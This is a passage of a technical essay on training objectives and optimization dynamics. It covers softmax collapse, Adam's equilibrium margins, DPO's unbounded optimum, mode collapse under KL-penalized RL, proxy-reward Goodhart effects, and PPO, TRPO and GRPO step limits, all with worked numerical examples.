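Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this failure softmax collapse. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and learns the general rule only much later. A typical task is addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Without weight decay, the networks sometimes began to generalize and then stopped when softmax collapse set in. The collapse occurred earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit arithmetic, and on the smallest datasets it occurred before test accuracy had improved at all.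 Replacing the softmax's exponentials with a function that grows more slowly let the networks generalize without weight decay.

Prieto and colleagues also found that, after the networks had fitted the data, the gradient pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean exactly the same direction). A step in that direction scales up the scores and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. When they removed this component from every update, the networks generalized quickly, without a long period of memorization first. In these tasks, then, most of the late gradient increased confidence, and only the small remainder improved what the network had learned.

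Training can continue after softmax collapse because the gradients on the wrong answers' scores do not round to zero and so keep changing the weights. Adam can also make the loss spike. While every example in a batch is past the cut-off, Adam's average squared gradient shrinks towards zero. If a few examples then fall back below the cut-off, their gradients return abruptly, and Adam divides them by a tiny number, which produces a step large enough to cause the spike.

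Barron and colleagues removed the cut-off by rewriting the gradient on the correct score, $1/(1+e^{-m})-1$, as $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$. This form keeps $e^{-m}$ in the numerator, where 32-bit numbers can represent it up to a margin $m$ of about 88.

### Weight decay as a brake

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, can stop the drift long before rounding does. With a decay rate of 0.0001, the equation for the one-weight model becomes $dw/dt=e^{-w}-0.0001\,w$, and the weight stops growing at about 7.2, where the two terms cancel.

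With Adam, the stopping point depends on a constant that developers seldom think about. It is a tiny number, ε, that Adam adds to the denominator of its step to avoid dividing by zero. AdamW, the version with weight decay, changes each weight θ by minus the step size times

$$\frac{\text{average gradient}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared gradient}}+\epsilon}+\lambda\theta$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Barron and colleagues derive the final margin as follows.

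1. At equilibrium the weights stop changing, so the gradient $g$ is constant and both averages settle. The expression above must equal zero, which requires $|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)=\lambda|\theta|$.
2. As long as $|g|$ is much larger than ε, the left side stays close to 1 however small the gradient becomes. It weakens only when $|g|$ falls below ε, and is then about $|g|/\epsilon$. The balance is therefore at about $|g|=\epsilon\lambda|\theta|$.
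3. After the fit, gradients shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$. Leaving out the factors other than ε gives $e^{-m}\approx\epsilon$, so

$$m\approx\log(1/\epsilon)$$

With Adam's default ε = 10^-8, the equilibrium margin is about 18.4. The omitted factors affect the margin only through their logarithms, so a decay ten times weaker would raise the margin by roughly 2.3.

The second step also shows why Adam raises confidence much faster than plain gradient descent. At a step size of 0.001, gradient descent would need about 16 billion steps to bring the one-weight model to a margin of 16.6. Adam without weight decay would need only tens of thousands, because its division cancels most of the gradient's shrinkage.

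Barron and colleagues tested the prediction on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 31, with $\lambda=1$ and 32-bit arithmetic:

| ε | Predicted margin | Final margin, corrected formula | Final margin, standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| 10^-12 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 |
| 10^-16 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 |

The corrected formula gave average test accuracies of 99% or more, compared with 94% to 97% for the standard one. At the default ε, the equilibrium is slightly above the 32-bit cut-off of 16.6, so a run with the standard formula hits the cut-off before weight decay can stop the growth. With ε at 10^-7 or more, the equilibrium is below the cut-off and training settles without spikes.

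Without weight decay, the margins kept rising after they passed $\log(1/\epsilon)$. On a harder task, predicting $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, the run with the standard formula reached 61% test accuracy before hitting the cut-off at around step 1,250. Its loss then spiked and its accuracy dropped to 23%, while the run with the corrected formula continued smoothly to 85%.

These networks are tiny and can fit their data perfectly. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. This is to be expected in pretraining, where models never fit every example.

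### Robustness that arrives late

Lyu and Li suggested that training for longer might also make networks robust, so that small changes to an image would not alter the answer. A larger normalized margin guarantees a larger distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. They measured noticeable gains in robustness. In 2024, Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues reported sudden jumps in robustness long after networks had fitted their data, and described this as a form of grokking.

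Much of the robustness that seems to develop after the data are fitted is an artifact of the attack used to measure it. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the jumps in robustness with the original attack, which follows the gradient of the loss to find a small change to the pixels that causes a mistake. Softmax collapse makes that gradient uninformative, so the attack fails even when a harmful change exists. They therefore scaled down the network's scores before running the same attack. On an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with log loss for a million steps, measured robustness rose greatly under the original attack but barely under the rescaled one.

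On MNIST, calculating the loss with 64-bit numbers eliminated the late jump. Networks trained with squared error also showed a jump, although that loss involves no softmax. Adam's division by very small averages caused that jump, and a larger ε prevented it. Some MNIST networks with unstable training did keep a little robustness against the stronger attacks. The instability may have switched off some units and left a simpler network, or the attacks may still have been too weak.

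These experiments are consistent with the margin theorem, which guarantees only slow growth, but they make it doubtful that simply training longer yields much robustness in practice. The late accuracy gains from grokking are better supported, because preventing softmax collapse promotes them rather than eliminating them.

### The infinite optimum of DPO

Extreme confidence may not change which answer a classifier picks, but a language model samples its responses from its probabilities, so when those become extreme, its behaviour does too. This matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of responses labelled with which one people prefer.

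DPO skips the separate reward model and applies log loss directly to the policy. Its margin for a pair is

$$m=\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_0(\text{preferred})}-\log\frac{\pi(\text{other})}{\pi_0(\text{other})}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and τ sets how strongly the method should hold the new policy near the old one. If people prefer the first response with probability $q$, the loss is lowest when $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, a standard result that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state for DPO. The best margin is 1.4 for a preference of 80%, 4.6 for 99% and infinite for 100%.

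Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one of two responses always wins, the optimal policy never gives the other, whatever the value of τ. A KL penalty cannot prevent this, because eliminating a response adds only a finite amount of KL, and an infinite difference in reward outweighs that at any finite penalty strength.

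Small samples of ratings are often unanimous even though real preferences rarely are. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response. If three people rate the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it, and with a single rating the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. When all the ratings agree, DPO has an infinite optimum that results from the small sample. At τ = 0.1, even the finite optimum for an 80% preference requires changing the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of about a million.

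Contradictory data can make the optimum finite, as happens with a classifier that cannot fit its examples. If people always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores satisfies all three preferences, and the loss is lowest when the three margins are zero.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, training a separate reward model helps keep rewards finite, because developers regularize the model and it underfits in practice. They also propose IPO, an alternative to DPO that replaces the log loss with a squared error. IPO's target for the difference in log-ratios is finite even when one response always wins, in which case it is $1/(2\tau)$. For τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the relative odds change by a factor of about 150.

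Training may not get close to DPO's optimum, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, as in the one-weight model, and developers can stop training early. Wills and colleagues cite evidence that methods such as DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly. They also point out that DPO's objective depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls. The lost probability then goes to other responses, possibly including ones that nobody rated.

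## Matching a distribution versus maximizing a reward

Log loss pushes a classifier towards complete certainty when every input in the training data has a single answer. In ordinary text, the same words can have many continuations, so log loss is lowest at moderate probabilities. Expected reward, the usual objective in RL, is highest when the model always gives the highest-scoring response, even if that response scores only slightly higher than the others.

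### Where log loss is lowest

Suppose that response $y$ follows a certain prompt with probability $d(y)$ in the data, and that a model gives it probability $\pi(y)$. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y d(y)\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y d(y)\log d(y)+\sum_y d(y)\log\frac{d(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. The other is the KL divergence from the data to the model, so training can lower the loss only by lowering this divergence. Because $\log x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$,

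$$\sum_y d(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}\le\sum_y d(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}-1\right)\le 0$$

where the sums cover the responses that occur in the data. The left side is minus the divergence. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the data's.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.90 nats. Raising A to 90% and splitting the rest evenly between B and C increases the loss to 1.26 nats, and always answering A makes the loss infinite.

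### Where expected reward is highest

The expected reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from output A to output B changes it by 0.01 times the difference in their rewards, whether A's probability is 60% or 1%. If B's reward is even slightly higher, every such move raises the expected reward until A's probability is zero.

If A, B and C now receive rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 0.90, the optimum is to answer B every time, although B's reward is only 0.01 higher than A's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it does not depend on a faulty reward or poor exploration, since a perfect reward has the same kind of optimum.

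Developers can counter the collapse by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$, the model before RL. The optimum is then the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example, with 1/β as its optimizing power:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into its KL divergence from any policy $\pi$ and rearranging gives

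$$\text{expected reward}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

The table shows the optimum for each objective, assuming that the base model matches the data:

| Objective | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.993 |
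| Reward with penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 1.000 |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.58 | almost 0 | 1.006 |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | almost 0 | 1.010 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.010 |

A and B are equally likely at β = 0.014, which is B's lead in reward divided by log 2, the logarithm of A's initial advantage. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

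*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every response above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. At β = 0.001, this guarantee has little practical value because the probability of A is only about 1 in 11,000.

This describes the optimum, which training may not reach. With plain gradient ascent, a small lead produces a small gradient, so a lead of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long to exploit as a lead of 1. But Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, removes this protection. It draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the group scores 1.00 and half 1.01, the rescaled rewards are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1.

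### RL with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the reward's evidence for each response. At β = 0.1, the prior odds are 2 to 1 for A and the evidence is 1.1 to 1 for B, so the posterior odds are about 1.8 to 1 for A. At β = 0.001, the same rewards give evidence of 22,000 to 1 for B.

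This explains why the penalty preserves much of the base model's variety when β is large. It doesn't establish how much evidence a reward of 1.01 provides, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on such settings. They also note that it doesn't explain why average reward in some experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. If rewards are Gaussian, the optimum's average reward rises by exactly $s\sqrt{2K}$ as β falls, which may be part of the explanation.

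The Bayesian view also applies only if there is a penalty. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers who use RL for reasoning tasks now turn the penalty off. The objective is then reward alone, so only the training process can keep the policy near the base model.

### How the proxy's optimum separates from the true one

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically what happens when the reward is only a proxy. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward function, the expected total reward is linear in these frequencies, so there is always an optimum at a corner, where the policy is deterministic.

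The proxy reward and the true reward each define a direction in the solid. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts in the interior and moves in the proxy's direction increases both rewards. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

The three responses show this on a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. The proxy rewards are still 1.00, 1.01 and 0.90, but the true values are 1, 0.8 and 0. The base model's average true value is 0.84. As the penalty weakens, the policy first moves probability away from C, which raises both the proxy reward and the true value. The average true value reaches 0.91 at β = 0.03, when C is nearly gone and the policy is close to the edge between A and B. The only way to raise the proxy reward further is to move probability from A to B, which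 lowers the average true value to 0.80, below the base model's 0.84.

Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in many small simulated environments. Optimizing the proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This shows that a decline is common but not inevitable, though it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because developers don't choose proxies at random. A stopping rule based on the largest plausible angle between the two rewards prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

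### Why RL reduces diversity

Dymetman cites growing evidence that RL on tasks with checkable answers raises a model's success rate on a single try but lowers the share of problems it can solve given many tries, sometimes below the base model's. The model seems to concentrate on fewer of the solutions it could already produce.

The linear objective explains this only partly, because the reward on such tasks is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states that the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response, but its proof shows that any mixture of correct responses does equally well. If A and B are correct and C is wrong, every split between A and B earns the maximum, so the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it. Adding even a very small KL penalty leaves only one optimum. As β shrinks, that optimum approaches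 what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to correct answers. In this example, the filtered model gives two thirds of the probability to A and one third to B.

Real training often produces a narrower distribution than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights to produce either "1" or "2" at random, with full reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds, so it does not explain a run that settled on 2.

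Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a feedback loop. If each outcome has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, gradient ascent on expected reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is outcome $i$'s reward minus the current average. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gets the larger push. With A and B correct and C wrong, solving the equation numerically shows A's lead over B growing from 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1 by the time C's probability has fallen from 10% to 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable even with KL regularization. That goes too far, because a KL penalty changes the objective and gives it an optimum at which every response keeps some probability.

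The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes mode collapse to the update rule and proposes an alternative that provides only a finite amount of reinforcement. Once the agent's predictions fully account for a reward, the update is zero.

Dymetman offers another explanation, which applies when the model cannot represent the filtered model exactly. In his example with five responses, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost as the filtered model does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When the penalty is weak, with β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective, even though it loses nearly all the variety for five extra points of accuracy.

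In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) also blame the direction of the KL divergence in the objective, which penalizes a policy heavily for giving responses that the target rules out but only lightly for missing some of the target's responses. They used other divergences to train a model towards the filtered distribution. Given many tries, it solved more problems on a theorem-proving benchmark than any earlier method they compared. Two months earlier, GX-Chen and colleagues had argued that a flexible enough model can match the target with either direction of KL, so the choice of target matters more. Both views can be right if large models are flexible enough to match the target but short training runs leave them far from it.

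### Changing the target

Several recent methods try to preserve diversity by changing RL's objective. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that the optimum makes them equally likely. With a threshold of 1.00 and β = 0.1, A and B would each get 48.5% of the probability. In many of their runs on the "1 or 2" task, the model learned to produce both numbers about equally often. In open-ended chat, their better variant gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, but by one measure its answers were still less diverse in meaning than the base model's.

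Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a grid with four equally good regions, this method found all four, while GRPO settled mostly on one. The method suits tasks where bad outcomes score near zero. In the three-response example, it would give C a probability of 31%, because C's reward of 0.90 is nearly as large as 1.01.

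*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as matching a reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. The method's basic target has the same form as $\pi^*$, so the two approaches differ less than that description suggests. The 32-billion-weight model averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO, and an AI judge rated its solutions nearly twice as diverse as those of the best alternative.

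Matching the intended distribution probably doesn't explain these gains. FlowRL's loss divides the log-probability of each response by its length. If all responses are 1,000 tokens long, this makes the exponent at the optimum 1,000 times as large, so the target is much more concentrated than the basic formula suggests. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) substituted random noise for the network that normalizes FlowRL's target, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. Their simplified version stably trained models with up to 235 billion weights. FlowRL also settled on one region in Sinha and colleagues' grid task.

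Another approach maximizes the logarithm of the success rate on each prompt. Raising a success rate by one percentage point adds the same expected reward whether it starts at 1% or 90%, but it raises the logarithm by 0.69 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. Training therefore puts more weight on difficult prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that expected reward is a first-order approximation to this logarithmic objective. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the gradient of the logarithmic objective combines the gradients for succeeding within one try, two tries, three tries and so on. The objective does not by itself favour variety within a prompt, since any mixture of correct answers gives a success rate of 100%.

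### Is log loss the safer objective?

The comparison so far seems to favour log loss. Its optimum is as varied as the data, and it doesn't push the model to turn a small advantage into near certainty. Korbak and colleagues argue that even the success of RL with a KL penalty comes from matching a distribution rather than maximizing reward.

One objection is that predicting text well can require modeling agents that optimize. Yudkowsky has argued that GPT models are trained to predict text, which can take more ability than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the factors, but a model has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, predicting a chess champion's next move may require searching for good moves, so log loss can reward a search process inside the network.

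The natural reply is that being able to work out what an optimizer would do is different from pursuing its goal. At the optimum of log loss, a model that has found the champion's best move still assigns it only the probability that the champion would play it. This reply is strong for text like the training data but weaker for unfamiliar text, where the training loss does not determine the model's predictions.

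Users can also ask a predictor for extreme continuations. If they could condition it on its response scoring in the top millionth, they would get the base model's distribution restricted to those responses, which has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original. KL-penalized RL with a pass/fail reward for reaching the same score approaches this distribution as the penalty goes to zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes this connection in general terms, describing RL with a weak penalty as an update that treats the reward as nearly certain evidence. If the highest scores come from errors in the proxy, both methods produce responses whose high scores are mistaken.

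An ordinary prompt, however, is a much weaker filter. Given the heading "A plan by a superhuman strategist", a good predictor should continue with what usually follows such headings, which so far is mostly human writing, much of it fiction. This limits what people can get from a predictor by prompting it, though the limit loosens as more training text comes from highly capable AI systems.

Log loss does not always change a model more gently than RL does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on new tasks and measured how much performance they lost on others. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss, caused more forgetting than RL. Removing RL's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. RL caused less forgetting because it trains on the model's own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting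 when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data.

Developers can also use log loss to maximize a reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point to methods such as STaR and RAFT, which keep a model's high-scoring responses and fine-tune on them with log loss. If each round kept the better half of the responses and the model learned to match them perfectly, after 20 rounds it would produce only responses from the top millionth of its original distribution. Although each round would fully minimize log loss, repeating the rounds would keep moving the model towards the highest-scoring response.

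## How step limits restrain policy optimization

The policy with the highest expected reward often gives the same response every time, so it matters how far RL moves a policy in that direction. The most widely used RL algorithms limit how much the policy can change in each update. These limits control how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. They also prevent failures that would end many runs early, so a policy trained with them can get closer to the optimum than one trained without.

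### The policy gradient

Gradient descent needs the slope of the objective with respect to the weights, but a reward such as "1 if the answer is correct" has no slope. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating the probability of each response instead. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The right side is an average over the policy's own responses, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, $A$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Responses the policy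 never samples contribute nothing to the estimate.

Sampling takes a lot of computation, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Lambert gives one to four as common. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, and algorithms correct for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

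The surrogate objective is the average of $\rho A$. It is reliable only while the new policy is close to the old one, but it always increases when the ratio $\rho$ of a response with a positive advantage $A$ grows.

### TRPO and PPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how large a step is safe. They proved that the new policy's expected reward is at least the surrogate's estimate minus a penalty, which is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation times

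$$C=\frac{4M\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible advantage and γ is the discount factor, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. An update that raises this lower bound also raises the expected reward, provided the advantages are exact. But with γ = 0.99 and $M$ = 1, $C$ is about 39,600. A KL divergence of only 0.01 nats would subtract 396 from the guaranteed reward, while the estimated gain could not exceed 100. Steps small enough to keep the guarantee would make training very slow.

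Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, δ:

$$\text{maximize the average of }\rho A\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\le\delta$$

The policies within the limit form the trust region. Solving this problem at every update is complicated, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO. It maximizes the average of

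$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a good response's probability once the ratio passes 1.2, and stops rewarding a decrease in a bad one's once the ratio falls below 0.8. If a bad response has instead become more probable, the minimum keeps the full gradient, which pushes its probability back down.

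For example, suppose a batch contains one response, with probability 0.10 and an advantage of 1. The policy has a single adjustable score $z$, with $\pi=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the slope of the surrogate is $\pi(1-\pi)/0.10$. With a step size of 0.1, PPO proceeds as follows:

| Step | Slope | Probability afterwards | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.108 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.118 | 1.18 |
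| 3 | 1.04 | 0.129 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.129 | 1.29 |

The third step begins inside the clipping range and ends outside it. Clipping then removes the gradient but doesn't bring the ratio back to 1.2. With a step size of 1, the first step would raise the probability to 0.215, a ratio of 2.15. Clipping would not affect that step because the ratio is 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient.

### How small steps add up

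After each round, the new policy becomes the old policy and the ratio returns to 1, so even if clipping worked perfectly, an action could become 1.2 times as probable in every round. At that rate, its probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.9 in 25 rounds, since $1.2^{25}$ is about 95.

A KL limit per update doesn't bound the total distance either. For a small change Δ in the weights,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}F\,\Delta$$

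where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the weights. KL divergence therefore grows with the square of the distance. If 100 steps of 0.001 nats each all point the same way, the distance is 100 times that of one step and the KL divergence is 10,000 times as large, or about 10 nats. In random directions the steps mostly cancel, and the total is only about 0.1 nats.

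The formula is only approximate for a change as large as 10 nats, but it is exact for a policy that draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. Moving the mean by 0.045 standard deviations changes such a policy by 0.001 nats. After 100 such moves in one direction, the mean has shifted by 4.5 standard deviations and the policy has changed by 10 nats. Schulman and colleagues' first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot changed the policy by about 0.02 nats. At that rate, 500 updates would add up to roughly 10 nats even if their directions were random.

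Unlike clipping, a penalty on the distance from the starting policy, such as a KL penalty with strength β, has a fixed reference point. Suppose an action starts at a probability of 0.01 and earns a reward 1 higher than the alternatives. With β = 0.2, the optimum gives it a probability of 0.60, and further training doesn't change that. Clipping alone would let the probability keep rising towards 1.

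### Does clipping enforce its limit?

The 2017 experiments seemed to show that clipping was essential. They compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Training with neither averaged −0.39 because it made the policy much worse than random on one task.

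Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the effect of clipping while training a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios in each update consistently exceeded PPO's limit, but the average KL divergence per update stayed small, comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats. Because the first step on each batch is the same with or without clipping, they argued that how much the policy changes in an update depends heavily on the optimizer and its settings, not just on the clipped objective.

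They also found that the standard PPO code contained nine extra features that its authors had barely described or left out of the paper, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task:

| Average reward | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
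| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the extras generally mattered more than choosing between PPO and TRPO. Removing the clipping lowered performance on two tasks and did not lower it on the third, a much milder result than the unclipped version's score of −0.39 in the original comparison. A likely reason is that Engstrom and colleagues retuned the other settings after removing it. The learning rates they selected for the unclipped version were five to eight times smaller than PPO's, so smaller steps could limit policy changes in place of clipping. Some limit on the step seems necessary, but it doesn't have to be clipping.

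*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the steps point in the right direction. It compared gradients estimated from the usual 2,000 or so actions with one estimated from ten million. The correlation was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. Later in training, steps that raised the surrogate objective often lowered the policy's actual average reward. The agents still improved, but ended far below the maximum possible reward. Noise this large also suggests that successive steps were far from perfectly aligned, so their KL divergence would add up more slowly than in the worst case.

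### Step limits for language models

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Instead, it uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.6, compared with 1 when half are correct. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

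The original GRPO objective contains two reference policies:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The ratio ρ compares the policy with the one that generated the latest batch, while the KL term compares it with the base model $\pi_0$. Only the KL term therefore limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_0$ over the whole of training. Many developers now set β to zero for reasoning tasks, which removes the KL term and leaves the length of training as the only limit on that distance. How the KL term affects the true reward is a separate question.

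When clipping limits the probability ratio to 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before it loses its gradient, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token could then rise from 0.01 to 0.9 in 19 rounds instead of 25.

Another variant, GSPO, clips one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Clipping each token separately hardly limits the response as a whole, because if each token in a 1,000-token response could become 1.2 times as probable, their combined ratio could in principle reach $1.2^{1000}$, or about 10^79. GSPO's suggested upper limit of 1.0004 allows a response of that length to become about 1.5 times as probable. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this limits the change in entropy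 more tightly than DAPO's clipping does for responses of up to about 600 tokens.

Several 2026 papers question whether a ratio is the right thing to limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes in its main example. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, but moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the range, but moves 19% of the total. Qi and colleagues therefore replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence between the two policies, such as the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but makes the range depend on the token's probability.

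Qi and colleagues also tested whether language models need a trust region when learning rates are as low as one millionth. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% on them. The model's score rose and then collapsed under two methods without a trust region, but came close to 100% under their own method.

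The collapse came from updates that cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring response by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking only them was enough to stabilize training. The limit also had to use the probabilities from the software that generated the text. The training software recomputes slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical, and training collapsed when the limit used those instead.

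In this experiment, only the method with a working step limit reached almost the highest possible training reward, so it is misleading to think of step limits mainly as restraining optimization.

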